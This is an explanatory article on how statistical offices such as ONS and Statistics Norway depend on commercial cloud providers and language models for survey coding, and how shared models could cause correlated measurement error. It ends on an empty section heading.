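# Shared cloud suppliers and AI models in official statistics, and the risk of correlated measurement error

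## How an official figure is made and where outside suppliers enter

Official statistics, such as the unemployment rate and the census count, are figures on the economy, population and society that public bodies produce under rules of independence and impartiality. In most countries one public body, the statistical office, produces the bulk of them. In the United Kingdom this is the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

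Statistical offices have always bought equipment from private firms, but two more recent purchases play a larger part in their work. One is cloud computing, in which a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google rents out computing, storage and software services so that the office need not run its own machines. The other is the foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that users adapt to many tasks. Offices mostly want large language models, the kind that works with text, because much of the information people give in surveys is text.

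Buying cloud services and buying a model carry different risks. If a cloud provider breaks down, raises its prices or receives an order from a foreign government, the statistical office may struggle to work or lose control of its data. A model that puts workers in the wrong industry changes the published number. If many countries use the same model, their numbers may be wrong in the same direction, which statisticians call correlated measurement error. Comparing the countries' numbers will not reveal this error.

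Use of the models is still at an early stage. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 survey of 37 national and four international organisations, in which 46% were using AI for data processing or experimenting with it. In the UK, such work remains mainly research, testing and administrative support, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026).

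The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) restates ten principles that the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. The preamble treats the professional independence of statistical offices as crucial. Under Principle 2, offices decide on methods for collecting, processing, storing and presenting data "according to strictly professional considerations". Principle 3 requires them to publish information on their sources and methods, and Principle 6 requires them to keep individual data confidential and use them only for statistical purposes. None of these principles forbids buying from outside suppliers, but Principle 2 applies to both cloud contracts, which cover storage, and coding models, which process data. An office that cannot explain how a vendor's model arrives at its output will also struggle to meet Principle 3. Principle 9, however, could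 support the use of a common model, because it commends international concepts, classifications and methods for the consistency they bring, and a common model could be seen as one more common method.

### From an address to a published share

The share of UK workers in each industry can be calculated from ONS's *Dataset EMP13*, a quarterly table of employment by industry that draws on the Labour Force Survey, a household survey. ONS warns that another series, mainly from employer surveys, gives a more reliable industrial breakdown. But the household figure is a more useful example here because people's own descriptions of their jobs have to be turned into codes. The stages are much the same in other countries. *GSBPM version v5.2* (2025), a reference model of statistical production from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, runs from sample selection through collection, coding, checking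 and weighting to the final totals.

For the Labour Force Survey, ONS first draws a sample of addresses at regular intervals from the Royal Mail's address list, according to its *Labour Force Survey (LFS) QMI* (2025). Since October 2023 it has drawn 25,800 addresses a quarter for most of Great Britain. It does not sort the sample by industry, so the sample may include too few people from a small industry. A cloud provider can store the list and run the selection program, but the selection does not require an AI model.

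Interviewers then question each household, mostly by visiting once and telephoning four more times at three-month intervals. In the third quarter of 2025, about 29,000 households responded. ONS is preparing an online replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, in which people type their own answers. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) gives November 2027 as the date for the switch if the evidence supports it, and lists industry and occupation data among the unsolved problems. In an online survey, a cloud provider can host the questionnaire and store the answers. A model can intervene more directly by asking questions. ONS's *Survey Assist*, still in its pilot phase in October 2025, uses a language model to write follow-up questions for people whose first answer is too vague. The model then influences what respondents say as well as how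 ONS classifies it.

The next stage is classification coding, which assigns each free-text answer to a category in an official list. The UK's list of industries, the Standard Industrial Classification, uses codes of up to five digits. An army chef belongs under defence in that list and under chefs in the separate list of occupations. Data Science Campus' *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)* describes ONS's older tool, which compares answers with matching rules that staff update by hand. A language model can take over much of this work. The cloud provider supplies the machines that run the coding program, and it also supplies the model if the office rents it from the same firm.

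An outside model can also enter the process indirectly. Insee, the French statistical office, has its own industry-coding model. Insee's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025) presents a way to retrain that model for the new European list of industries with a language model's help. If a language model labels the training data, its mistakes can carry over into a program that the office owns and runs itself.

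Weighting makes the sample resemble the population. ONS sets the weights so that, for instance, the weights of all 18-year-old men in the survey add up to the number of such men in the country. A cloud provider can supply the computing, but the arithmetic needs no language model. Weights can compensate for groups that respond less often, but they do not correct a wrong industry code, because the miscoded worker's full weight goes to the wrong industry.

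Finally, the office adds up the weights in each industry, divides by the total and publishes the results six weeks after the survey period ends. A cloud provider may host the database and the website. An AI model may draft summaries or answer users' queries, and a mistake in either misdescribes the published figure but doesn't change it.

### How a retrieval-based system picks a code

Survey Assist builds on ClassifAI, an experimental program from ONS's data science unit. Its design uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model works from the results of a search. For example, a respondent asked what their employer mainly does might type "school".

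1. The system looks for a direct match. "Primary school" has one and gets its code at once. "School" does not, because several codes could fit.
2. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the language model, turns each official category description into a vector, a long row of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar rows. The same embedding model converts the respondent's answer.
3. The program compares the answer's vector with every category's vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way. The nearest categories form a shortlist.
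4. The language model receives the answer, the shortlist and a set of instructions. It returns one code or, if it cannot decide, the verdict "uncodable" and a suggested follow-up question.
5. In Survey Assist the respondent answers the follow-up, and the system assigns a code from the fuller information.

Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI* reports a test of steps 2 to 4 on several thousand UK survey answers. The system used MiniLM, a small embedding model, for the search and Google's Gemini-Pro for the choice. It agreed with human coders slightly more often than an older statistical method did. The designers can replace either model.

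A language model that has to choose from a shortlist cannot choose a category that the search missed. Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*, had this problem with 1,000 Zambian survey records. For industry, their search kept the 20 nearest of 419 codes. Residual categories, labelled "not elsewhere classified", were often left out because their descriptions don't closely resemble any actual job, so the team added the nearest one to every shortlist. Data Science Campus got worse results without a shortlist, both when it gave the model the whole index and when it relied on what the model had learned about the classification in training.

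### Sampling error, bias and misclassification

Suppose that 10% of a country's workers are in manufacturing, and that the statistical office interviews a random sample of all workers. Chance will put slightly too many or too few manufacturing workers in the sample. The resulting gap between the estimate and the true figure is sampling error. Bias is the gap that would remain on average if the office repeated the survey many times. Misclassification, which means assigning a record to the wrong category, is one of several sources of bias. Another is non-response, which worsened at ONS when the pandemic forced its interviewers to switch from doorstep to telephone interviews.

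Now let the coding tool send 20% of manufacturing workers to other industries (people in industrial bakeries to retail, say) and 1% of all other workers to manufacturing. On average the office will find

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.089,

or 8.9%. The bias is −1.1 percentage points, and 2.9% of records are in the wrong category. The table shows what happens as the sample grows, on the assumption of a simple random sample, whose typical sampling error is √(p(1−p)/n) for a measured share p and n workers.

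| Workers in the sample | Where 95% of estimates fall | Bias | Average share of records miscoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.1% to 10.7% | −1.1 points | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.3% to 9.5% | −1.1 points | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 8.7% to 9.1% | −1.1 points | 2.9% |

With 1,000 workers, the range includes the true 10%, and nobody would notice the bias. If the office used 100,000 workers instead, it would publish a much narrower range around the wrong number.

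Misclassification does not always produce bias, though. If the tool had moved 2.2% of other workers into manufacturing instead of 1%, the workers wrongly added would have offset those wrongly removed. The measured share would have been the correct 10%, even with 4% of records miscoded. A tool can therefore make more mistakes and give a more accurate figure, and an office cannot work out from an accuracy rate alone how far off its published shares are. The errors would also stop cancelling out if the true share changed. If manufacturing shrank from 10% to 5% of workers, the same tool would report about 6.1%, so a fall of 5 percentage points would look like one of 3.9.

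ONS has had a case of this kind without any AI. In 2022 it discovered that it had been assigning people in several surveys to the wrong occupations since adopting a new occupation list in 2021. The coding process mishandled extra details, such as whether an accountant was "qualified". ONS (2022) rated 209 of the 412 detailed occupations as potentially highly affected, meaning that the fault could have affected more than half the cases in each. The estimated net effect on the broad occupational groups was only −0.2% to +0.3%, because most of the miscoded people had been placed in similar occupations. The headline figures were therefore still usable, but counts of detailed occupations, such as a particular kind of accountant, were less reliable. The surveys had a common error, the part of a measurement error that all users of the same tool share, although here all the users were in one office.

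### What two offices can have in common

Statistical offices can overlap in four ways: they can use the same cloud provider, the same model, different models from the same firm, or models from different firms that behave alike.

Sharing a cloud provider exposes two offices to the same outages, price rises and legal orders, but it does not by itself give them the same measurement errors, because each office chooses the software it runs. If one office codes its answers with matching rules and the other with a language model, their coding errors have no more in common than if each owned its computers. *WP12 LLM prototype A* (Engdahl, 2026) gives a small example. At a two-day event in Lisbon in June 2025, staff from several European statistical offices built three different AI prototypes on one shared cloud platform: one summarised reports, one extracted figures from documents and one classified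 web pages. The tasks were too different for anyone to compare errors, but the prototypes show that the platform did not dictate the software. Two of them did depend on language models available there, and offices that choose from the same platform's models can end up using the same one.

A breakdown can still affect the figures by causing missing answers. In May 2026 a systems error at ONS, unrelated to any cloud provider, moved too many telephone interviewers from the Labour Force Survey to its replacement. The resulting drop in response rates lasted from 3 May to 10 June (ONS, 2026). McKeown and Lambert write that the effect on headline estimates was minimal, with small but noticeable effects on hours worked. An office can see missing interviews in its daily counts, but a wrong code is harder to spot because it looks like any other code.

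Two offices that use the same version of a model, with the same instructions and list of categories, should mostly get the same codes for the same text, including wrong codes. In practice their languages, lists and instructions will differ, and how much error they still share has to be measured.

Different models from one firm create a weaker link than a single shared model does. If the developer reused training data and methods, mistakes may carry over from one model to the next, but the models are not interchangeable. In the Zambian test, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was significantly more accurate than the cheaper GPT-5 Nano on industry codes, but not on occupation codes.

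Models from rival firms may also behave alike, perhaps because they were trained on much the same text. Contracts would not reveal this, so someone has to run the models on the same records and compare their mistakes. The term "monoculture" covers both this case and the simpler one where many organisations rely on a single model.

A coding system contains more than one model, so two offices can also share some components of a system but not others. Rossow and colleagues compared seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of which chose codes from shortlists produced by the same Google embedding model. When the right code was missing from the shortlist, switching to another language model could not recover it. A register of suppliers is also not a reliable guide to who depends on whom. In its public record of Survey Assist, ONS entered "No" under external supplier involvement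 but further down named Google as the vendor of the language models.

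## What statistical offices buy, and from whom

Several statistical offices now run routine production on a commercial cloud, and in the documented cases the provider is Google or Amazon. Use of commercial language models is less advanced. The UK, Norwegian and Zambian cases below include trials of them for coding survey answers, and the Australian office used ChatGPT to draft text, but none of these offices is known to use one to code the answers behind its published figures. The table lists cases in which a contract notice, an office's own page, a paper or a press report identifies what the office uses. It is incomplete, and other offices, such as the Canadian or German one, may buy the same services. A dash marks an unidentified supplier or model.

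| Office | Cloud provider | AI model | Task | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Google | – | Processing the 2021 census of England and Wales | Production |
| UK | Google and Amazon | – | General hosting and software | Production |
| UK | – | Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash | Follow-up questions and industry codes (Survey Assist) | Trial |
| Norway | Google | – | Storing and processing production data | Production |
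| Norway | – | OpenAI's ChatGPT, then self-hosted models | Coding purchases in the household budget survey | Trial |
| Australia | Amazon | – | Running the 2021 census | Production |
| Australia | Amazon | The office's own model | Coding occupations | Production since October 2025 |
| Australia | – | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Drafting task lists for 1,076 occupations | Finished, with staff review |
| Zambia | – | Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta | Coding industries and occupations | Trial |
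| Zimbabwe | – | SOCCoder, an open-source package | Coding occupations | Launched October 2025 |

### Google and Amazon as hosts

ONS chose Google Cloud to process data from more than 25 million households within six weeks, according to Information Age's *ONS chooses Google Cloud as partner for 2021 Census*. It also used Amazon under a £2 million contract for 2020 to 2022 (ONS, 2021). ONS's *Google Cloud Platform Services Call-Off Contract* (2025), a notice of a planned purchase, puts the cost of Google's services "for all ONS requirements" at £15 million before tax, from November 2025 to October 2029. Another ONS notice (2025) lists a further planned £2.5 million of Google hosting for the year from December 2025.

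Statistics Norway adopted a cloud-first strategy in 2018. In *Geopolitical uncertainty and the cloud*, a paper from inside the office, Thindberg writes that it has since moved substantial parts of its data, services and production to Google, and judges most of the risks low or moderate. All production data on the new platform, Dapla, are stored in Google's Finnish region. Child welfare statistics also use Google's cloud, and in *Inter-agency collaboration*, Grebstad and Beyrer credit the new system with more frequent deliveries of data. Statistics Norway already depended on commercial suppliers before the move, when it used software from Oracle, SAS and Microsoft.

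A government's overall cloud spending is a poor guide to what its statistical office uses. ITPro's *AWS cloud contract could cost Home Office over £1 billion* cites a count of 249 cloud contracts held by UK public bodies, worth more than £1.64 billion. Amazon has about 74% of the total, Microsoft about 22%, and Google and Oracle share the remaining 4%. The Home Office and the tax authority account for nearly half of the money. ONS's preference for Google is therefore unusual in the British government. A long failure at Amazon would hurt far more of that government than one at Google, but would probably hurt ONS less.

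### The Australian cases

The Australian Bureau of Statistics ran its 2021 census on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which describes it as the first Australian census on any cloud. The bureau then set out to replace its occupation-coding tool, the "intelligent coder", which ran on the bureau's own machines and could handle only a limited number of records. The replacement was to run on AWS and use Amazon's machine-learning and language-model technology, according to iTnews' *ABS "extensively" tests AWS-based occupation autocoder for June launch*. The reporter heard bureau staff speak at an Amazon conference while attending as Amazon's guest. Readers of the report could easily conclude that an Amazon language model now chooses Australians' occupation codes.

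The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *WoAG Occupation Coding Service User Guide* (2025), in the version for the launch on 22 October, describes a service that uses hierarchical support vector machines. A support vector machine, a technique from the 1990s, learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between categories. The models follow the levels of the official occupation list, from broad one-digit groups down to six-digit occupations. The intelligent coder used the same technique, so the bureau seems to have changed the computing infrastructure more than the method. Other agencies' systems log in with tokens from an Amazon product, but the launch page, the bureau's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service* (2025), mentions "cloud compute" without naming a provider. Neither the launch page nor the guide's account of the design mentions a language model.

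The service's typical mistakes come from the bureau's own design and data. The model treats any text entered as a job description, so it codes "prisoner" as a correctional officer and "student" as a student services adviser. If a person enters two jobs in one box, it tends to choose the code most common for that combination in its training data. The bureau offers the service to government, industry and the public as a single occupation coder, so all its users can end up with the same wrong codes. Shared errors can therefore arise without a foreign or commercial supplier, although in this case the bureau can retrain the model itself. iTnews reported that the service coded about 95% of records in tests without human help, but that figure measures how much clerical work remains, not how many of the codes were right.

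The bureau also used a commercial language model, ChatGPT, to update the Australian and New Zealand list of occupations. The list describes the main tasks of each occupation, and ChatGPT produced the first drafts of these descriptions for all 1,076. The Canberra Times' *Government getting high-quality results from AI* (2024), an opinion piece that the Treasury ministers' website also carries, describes how analysts refined a prompt of more than 480 words until precision and recall both reached about 69%. At that precision, about three in ten of the tasks in the drafts were wrong, and at that recall, the drafts missed about three in ten of the tasks they should have included.

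Analysts then reviewed the drafts and built on them, and the project saved an estimated 1,600 hours. In one test, two-thirds of the experts failed to tell ChatGPT's descriptions from those of human experts. This mainly shows that the drafts read like expert work, though the opinion piece presents it as a sign of quality. A reviewer can easily overlook a missing task when the rest of the list looks professional.

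An error in a task list could affect any clerk or program that codes by that list. It could also reach the bureau's own coding service, whose user guide advises agencies recoding old data to add the official occupation descriptions to the input because the model works better with more text. Any of ChatGPT's wording that remains in those descriptions could therefore influence a model that OpenAI did not supply. There is no evidence that an error has spread this way.

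### Trials and shared tools in Africa

Zambia's statistical agency supplied the records on which Rossow and colleagues tested seven language models, but it had not adopted any of the models. The International Growth Centre, the research organisation behind the test, listed installing the method at the agency as one of the project's next steps. With the design as tested, the agency would depend on Google for the search stage, whichever firm's model it used to choose the code.

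Some statistical offices use open-source tools, which reduce their dependence on large firms. Zimbabwe's office began automating its occupation coding in October 2025 with SOCCoder, an open-source package, and technical help from ONS's data science unit (Munongerwa, 2025, *Automating Occupation Coding in Zimbabwe*). Norway's platform uses Onyxia, an open-source portal for data analysis that came from the French office.

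### How procurement creates dependence

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, recently bought cloud services with little competition. It wants to move all its services out of three Fujitsu-run data centres by June 2028. HMRC's record of the purchase, *Procurement for the provision of Hyperscaler Services to enable Data Centre Exit* (2025), includes an award notice dated 23 March 2026 for a ten-year, £473 million contract with Amazon.

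HMRC had narrowed the field from the start. In an early notice on Find a Tender (2025), the UK's procurement website, it required the contractor to be a "hyperscaler", meaning one of the largest cloud providers, and expected to appoint only one. HMRC explained in its tender notice that it had no time for a full test of the market. Instead it sent questions to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle and held a two-hour conversation with each. Oracle and Microsoft dropped out, followed by IBM and Google, according to Computer Weekly's *Flaws in government procurement show in HMRC £473m AWS award*. HMRC told The Stack that it follows government procurement rules, which may well be true, but with only Amazon left it could not threaten to go elsewhere.

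Bill McLuggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the UK government, told Computer Weekly that a customer loses virtually all its leverage once it has rebuilt its systems for one cloud. Customers stay because moving to another supplier takes money and time and lowers quality. HMRC provided for an exit within the contract period, but the tender also lets it buy optional extras from the winner, including service redesign and staff training, both of which could make leaving harder.

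Critics of the Amazon deal are right that competition was weak, but the Fujitsu arrangement HMRC was leaving was also a form of lock-in. In June 2025 HMRC gave Fujitsu a £220.3 million contract to keep the old data centres running, after receiving only one tender. In *Data Centre Services & Project Services* (2025) HMRC ruled out any other contractor because the applications ran on Fujitsu's infrastructure and some of the services used Fujitsu's intellectual property. According to HMRC, the system that administers income tax under Self Assessment runs in a proprietary Fujitsu environment under a separate three-year contract.

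This contract matters for official statistics because ONS uses tax records. The monthly UK count of employees on payrolls, for instance, comes from what employers report to HMRC. The tender notice leaves the description of the services to an annex, so it is unclear whether those records will move to Amazon under the contract. If they do, an outage at Amazon could delay the statistics.

ONS's own dependence has grown in smaller steps, through framework agreements. These fix terms with suppliers in advance, so public bodies can place orders, known as call-offs, without running a full tender each time. In February 2025 ONS raised the value of a call-off for Google services, bought through a reseller called Qodea, from £9 million to £10.62 million. It did not hold a new competition because a rule allows increases of up to half the original value, according to ONS's *Google Cloud Platform Services*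 (2025). A second ONS notice with the same title records a further increase of £60,000 three months later, because more people were using the platform. ONS then seems to have signed with Google itself in October 2025, according to *Google Cloud EMEA Limited*, an entry on the tender-collating site BidsFactory.

Central deals also steer public bodies towards suppliers they already know. The UK government's purchasing agency has negotiated common terms with Amazon, and Contracts Finder (2025) records one public body's order under them, worth up to £7.8 million. The notice does not state a discount, so readers cannot tell how much the body would have lost by going elsewhere. A free or discounted trial could have a similar effect, because an office that has built its prototype around one provider's services has to rebuild it to leave. But frameworks can also protect buyers. Statistics Norway buys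 under a European framework for research organisations, which Thindberg counts among the office's contractual safeguards.

An office can also depend on firms other than its cloud provider. ONS uses VMware, software that divides one physical computer into many virtual ones, on machines in Amazon's cloud. When VMware's owner, Broadcom, withdrew its products from UK resellers, ONS had to buy directly from Broadcom. It committed £504,334 over two years without a competition, according to ONS's *Contract 1. VMWare cloud and Licences call off* (2025).

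Skills and data formats tie an office to a supplier more slowly. According to Contracts Finder (2024), Google's consultants had a contract for 2025 to advise on the design of the Integrated Data Service, a platform where analysts can use data from across the UK government. Their advice may be good, but Google gains nothing from a design that is easy to move to Amazon. Statistics Norway tries to limit the problem by avoiding services that only one provider offers. It keeps data in an open file format, writes its analysis in open programming languages and runs its programs on Kubernetes, open-source software that works on any large cloud.

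Even so, Norway's experience suggests that moving is hard. In *More Than Just Code*, Falch, head of IT architecture at Statistics Norway, describes "intense operational friction" in the migration, which began with conflicting methods and missteps. In a review of its quality work, the office also lists time pressure among the difficulties of the new platform. Open formats should make a second move easier, but the office would still have to retrain staff and rebuild processes while publishing on schedule.

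### What surveys and contract registers leave out

The broadest recent survey of statistical offices comes from AIML4OS, a four-year European project on AI and machine learning in official statistics. Of the 29 institutions that answered, nearly all of them European, 26 said they used machine learning. That count includes offices using older techniques like the Australian one, so it doesn't show how many use language models. According to AIML4OS's *WP4 Survey 1 Results*, 16 of the 26 had no rules specific to machine learning, though ten of those 16 were discussing some. Existing rules most often concerned data protection. Only one office mentioned restrictions on generative AI tools.

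In their answers about skills, 20 of the 26 offices rated their grounding in statistics and mathematics as sufficient or better, but 23 needed to improve at putting models into production, and only one considered itself good enough at it. Offices with this mix of skills may be able to judge a model but not run one, which would make renting from a supplier attractive.

In its first survey, AIML4OS asked about organisation, quality standards, staff and obstacles, but did not count suppliers. Its second survey collects details of individual projects for a public knowledge base. The description of that survey does not mention suppliers either, so it is not yet clear whether the knowledge base will name the models and clouds used in each project.

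Spending records have different gaps. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reports that UK public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts without a competitive process since the change of government in 2024. The campaign group used a dataset that finds contracts by keywords such as "AI" and leaves out long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers, so the dataset would miss much of what a statistical office buys. The largest contract in it pays two consultancies to train civil servants. The group says the law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the dataset.

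A coding model could cost far less than those thresholds. Rossow and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 Nano could code a full year of Zambia's survey, covering 10,400 households, for less than $10. At the same rate, a million records would cost about $1,070. The lowest threshold Good Law Project quotes for compulsory competition is £207,720. An office could therefore hand all its occupation coding to one firm's model without outsiders noticing the contract, especially if the charge were part of its cloud bill.

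A low price also makes a model look easy to replace, but a new model may code the same answers differently and cause a series break, a shift in the published series with no change in the economy. Thindberg calls swapping one AI model for another easy and moving a production platform hard, which is right as engineering. To trace a series break caused by a swap, users would need to know which version of which model coded each series. None of these surveys, notices and office pages provides that information, or the share of any country's official figures that depends on a single provider.

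## The case for commercial cloud with a way out

A statistical office that refuses to rent from Google or Amazon still depends on other firms for its databases, statistical software and hardware. Some officials therefore think an office should use the best commercial cloud it can get and make sure it can leave. Statistics Norway has acted on this view since 2018 and has published its reasoning. The programme of the Nordic Statistical Meeting (2026) lists Thindberg's assessment of the risks for 25 August.

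The first argument for renting cloud services is scale. Statistics Norway had 826 employees at the end of 2025, excluding interviewers, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (Statistisk sentralbyrå, 2026). An organisation of that size can hardly match the security teams of a large provider, or install enough computing power for the occasional heavy job. A cloud can also keep data out of reach of a physical attack. *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025) describes how Ukraine moved critical registers to private and public clouds after Russia's full-scale invasion and kept its digital services running.

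### How a move to another provider would work

If Statistics Norway had to move one of its statistics from Google to another cloud, it would begin by copying the data. It would not need to convert the files, because its platform, Dapla, uses Parquet, a public file format that many firms' software can read. In the older systems, data and calculations were tied to products from Oracle and SAS.

Staff write the programs in R and Python and package each one in a container with the software it needs. Kubernetes starts the containers and keeps them running according to a written description. Statistics Norway uses Kubernetes through Nais, a platform from the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration. According to Nais' *Migrating to GCP*, moving a minimal application from in-house servers to Google Cloud takes five minutes and one changed setting. Few statistical systems are that simple, and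 leaving Google would mean moving in the opposite direction, but the same program can evidently run in both places.

The statisticians would keep Onyxia, the French portal through which they reach their tools. To check the move, they could run the old and new platforms side by side and compare the data at each of Dapla's five "data states", which range from source data to final output. They could then find where a discrepancy began. Falch calls the combination of open languages and cloud-native design a "portable ecosystem", mainly because offices can exchange programs across borders, which is a smaller job than moving a whole production platform.

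Security would take more work. Dapla's outer boundary depends on VPC Service Controls, a Google product that restricts where data can go, and Google manages the encryption keys. Other providers sell equivalents, but Statistics Norway would have to rewrite and retest its rules. Its policy of avoiding services that only one provider offers therefore has exceptions in the part of the system where a mistake could expose personal data.

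Open-source software also brings some dependence. In *Can we build a truly agnostic, cloud-native data platform?* (2025), a conference abstract about Onyxia, Insee accepts that the portal is tied to containers and to object storage, the usual way of keeping files in a cloud. All the large providers offer both, so an office should still be able to change provider, but returning to older in-house servers could be harder.

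### The six ratings

Thindberg compares Statistics Norway's commercial cloud with two alternatives and rates the risk of all three. One alternative is a fully European cloud, with a European owner and no US-licensed software in its critical parts. The other is the office's own servers, upgraded for modern demands.

| Risk | Commercial cloud | European cloud | Own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and foreign intelligence | Low | Medium | High |
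| Forced suspension of the service | Low | Low | Low |
| Exit cost and lock-in | Medium | Medium | High |
| Price and contract terms | High | High | High |
| Privacy and data-transfer law | Medium | Low | Low |
| Political control and continuity | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The confidentiality ratings mostly reflect the danger of hacking. Thindberg cites Norwegian intelligence assessments in which Russia, China and Iran are the main threats, and argues that the largest providers are better equipped to resist them than an office with its own servers. Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) spent three years trying to break into Norwegian systems to test them, and found that old, unsupported software was among the most persistent weaknesses. A European provider would be outside US jurisdiction, but Thindberg considers its technical security weaker than that of the largest American providers.

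The risk of forced suspension is rated low everywhere. US orders have cut off an email account at the International Criminal Court and, in June 2026, two AI models, but Thindberg does not expect such orders to extend to a statistical office's cloud infrastructure. Suspension could also affect an office's own servers, because most commercial software stops working without a valid licence.

Both clouds get a medium rating for exit cost because of the open formats and languages. Thindberg rates the office's own servers worse because few people still have the skills to run the old products, and because migrations away from them often leave the original system in use.

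Price is a high risk for all three. Cloud providers sometimes restructure their prices, while an office with its own servers has to pay for new hardware and rising licence fees. Statistics Norway attributes the 2025 rise in its licence costs to general inflation, a weak krone, greater use of Dapla and the renewal of a long contract at a higher price. Its bill for external computing power fell by 1.6 million kroner that year after it made its systems more efficient.

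Thindberg also argues that a customer who can leave keeps some bargaining power. Stoltz (2026), who heads Norway's state marketplace for cloud services, is less hopeful. *Markedskonsentrasjon i offentlig sektor* describes a dysfunctional Norwegian cloud market in which nine suppliers control half of public-sector sales and no single buyer can negotiate. If Stoltz is right, portability lets an office leave a supplier that charges too much but gives it little chance of negotiating a lower price.

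The data-transfer rating concerns European privacy law, which restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker protection. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement for transfers to the United States in 2015 and its successor in 2020. The current one dates from 2023. If the court struck that down too, Statistics Norway might have to change provider. Thindberg thinks this unlikely because both sides would lose so much, and gives a rating of medium. Using a European cloud or the office's own servers would remove the problem.

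Political control is a medium risk for all three because American software is widespread in the public sector, whichever machines it runs on. Norwegian politicians could also create pressure to leave. A proposal before Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, describes the public sector's dependence on American IT systems as a serious and untenable risk to national sovereignty.

### The keys that Google holds

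Thindberg admits that Google administers the keys to the data it encrypts in its Finnish data centre. The CLOUD Act, a US law, covers data that American providers hold abroad, so a US order could compel Google to disclose readable records even though they are stored in Finland.

Statistics Norway accepts the risk because an order would cover particular people or organisations, not the whole dataset. Thindberg adds that the order would need a concrete connection to national security or terrorism, which statistical records are very unlikely to have. This understates the law's reach, because the CLOUD Act also applies to warrants in ordinary criminal investigations. But investigators would usually have better sources than records from which the office has removed people's direct identifiers.

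Statistics Norway could narrow the gap. Markedsplassen for skytjenester (2025), the state marketplace that Stoltz runs, lists two options for a more secure public cloud: customer-managed keys and "hold your own key", which keeps the key out of the provider's possession. The office has adopted neither, and it has not placed its most sensitive data with a qualified European provider.

Managing keys also creates risks, because an office that loses its keys loses its data. NSM concluded in 2020 that most cloud incidents came from customers' configuration mistakes, not provider failures. A US order is unlikely, but the harm it could cause also matters. Official statistics depend on people's willingness to answer, and a single publicised disclosure could reduce that willingness among far more people than the few whose records were disclosed. Thindberg says that the office will reconsider if the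 threat, the law or its use of the platform changes materially, but a disclosure might already have happened by then.

### Real legacy systems and ideal ones

Thindberg's main argument is that a commercial cloud should be compared with the systems an office already has, including their security flaws and their own forms of lock-in. Thindberg says public bodies tend instead to compare the cloud's risks with an ideal in-house system that nobody has built, and to overlook the long-term cost of changing platforms.

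Statistics Norway's records support this. The office describes Dapla as more secure than its old in-house production systems. The old systems are also hard to leave. In January 2026 the office invited bids to replace two leased Oracle database racks in its own computer centre, at an estimated 22 million kroner. The tender notice, *Oracle Exadata Cloud at Customer* (Statistisk sentralbyrå, 2026), specifies an equivalent system of the same Oracle type for four years, with a possible fifth. Keeping systems in its own computer centre evidently doesn't prevent an office from being locked in to an American supplier.

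Jarnecki reaches a similar view from 51 interviews and other research on four European countries. He finds that fears about the CLOUD Act and technical lock-in are often overstated, but treats dependence and geopolitical exposure as real concerns. Amazon Web Services supported the project, though Jarnecki says the research was independent.

The Oracle lease also complicates Thindberg's case. If Statistics Norway uses the extra year, the racks will stay until 2031. Until it has moved all its statistics, it needs licences for both the old and new systems and carries the risks of both. In the short run, then, the cloud makes the office dependent on Google as well as Oracle. The office will get the full benefits Thindberg expects only when it switches off the old systems.

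A deeper problem with the comparison is that Thindberg defines the in-house alternative as servers upgraded for modern demands, but rates it largely on the faults of the legacy systems. Parquet, R, Python and Kubernetes can all run on an office's own servers, and Nais supports both in-house servers and Google Cloud. An office could therefore modernise its software in-house and remove much of the lock-in without renting from Google, so the high exit-cost rating is an argument against old software, wherever it runs. The office would still have to buy hardware and find security staff, which may be reason enough to choose the cloud.

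### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings are qualitative judgements by an employee of the office that made the choice. Thindberg gives reasons for them but no scoring rule that others could use to reproduce the table. Small differences between the columns therefore need checking, although the ratings may still be right and Thindberg is candid about the paper's weak points.

The comparison with a European cloud is especially close because only two rows differ. Commercial cloud does better on confidentiality and worse on data-transfer law. Its advantage on confidentiality rests on the claim that European providers have weaker technical security, for which Thindberg cites no evidence. The European cloud's medium rating on political control is also doubtful. Thindberg points out that European providers running US-licensed software would remain exposed to a transatlantic dispute,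 but the European cloud in the table excludes such software from its critical parts. If its rating on political control were low, the European cloud would be ahead on two rows and behind on one.

The choice also depends on how a reader weighs the rows of the table. Thindberg acknowledges that someone who expects relations with the United States to deteriorate quickly would give more weight to forced suspension, data-transfer law and political control. Commercial cloud never has the best rating outright on those rows, and it has the worst on data-transfer law. Such a reader could accept every rating and still prefer one of the alternatives.

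A sensible choice for one office can be risky for a country. NSM judged in 2020 that the benefits of cloud outweigh the drawbacks for most organisations that assess the risks properly. In 2026 it warned about Norway's dependence on a few foreign providers. Thindberg accepts both points, but the six ratings apply to one office at a time. If a crisis forced many public bodies to leave the same provider at once, they would compete for the same replacement capacity and engineers.

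The assessment covers continuity, control and cost, but not measurement error in AI models or a supplier's interest in what official figures show about its own industry. Moving a biased coding model to another cloud would not remove the bias.

But infrastructure can occasionally change a number directly. In 2025, unstable IT systems caused part of the production run for Statistics Norway's bankruptcy statistics to repeat several times, and duplicate records entered the published figures for the first quarter. The office noticed and corrected the error soon after publication. It does not say whether the old or the new systems were at fault.

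### A move that no office has timed

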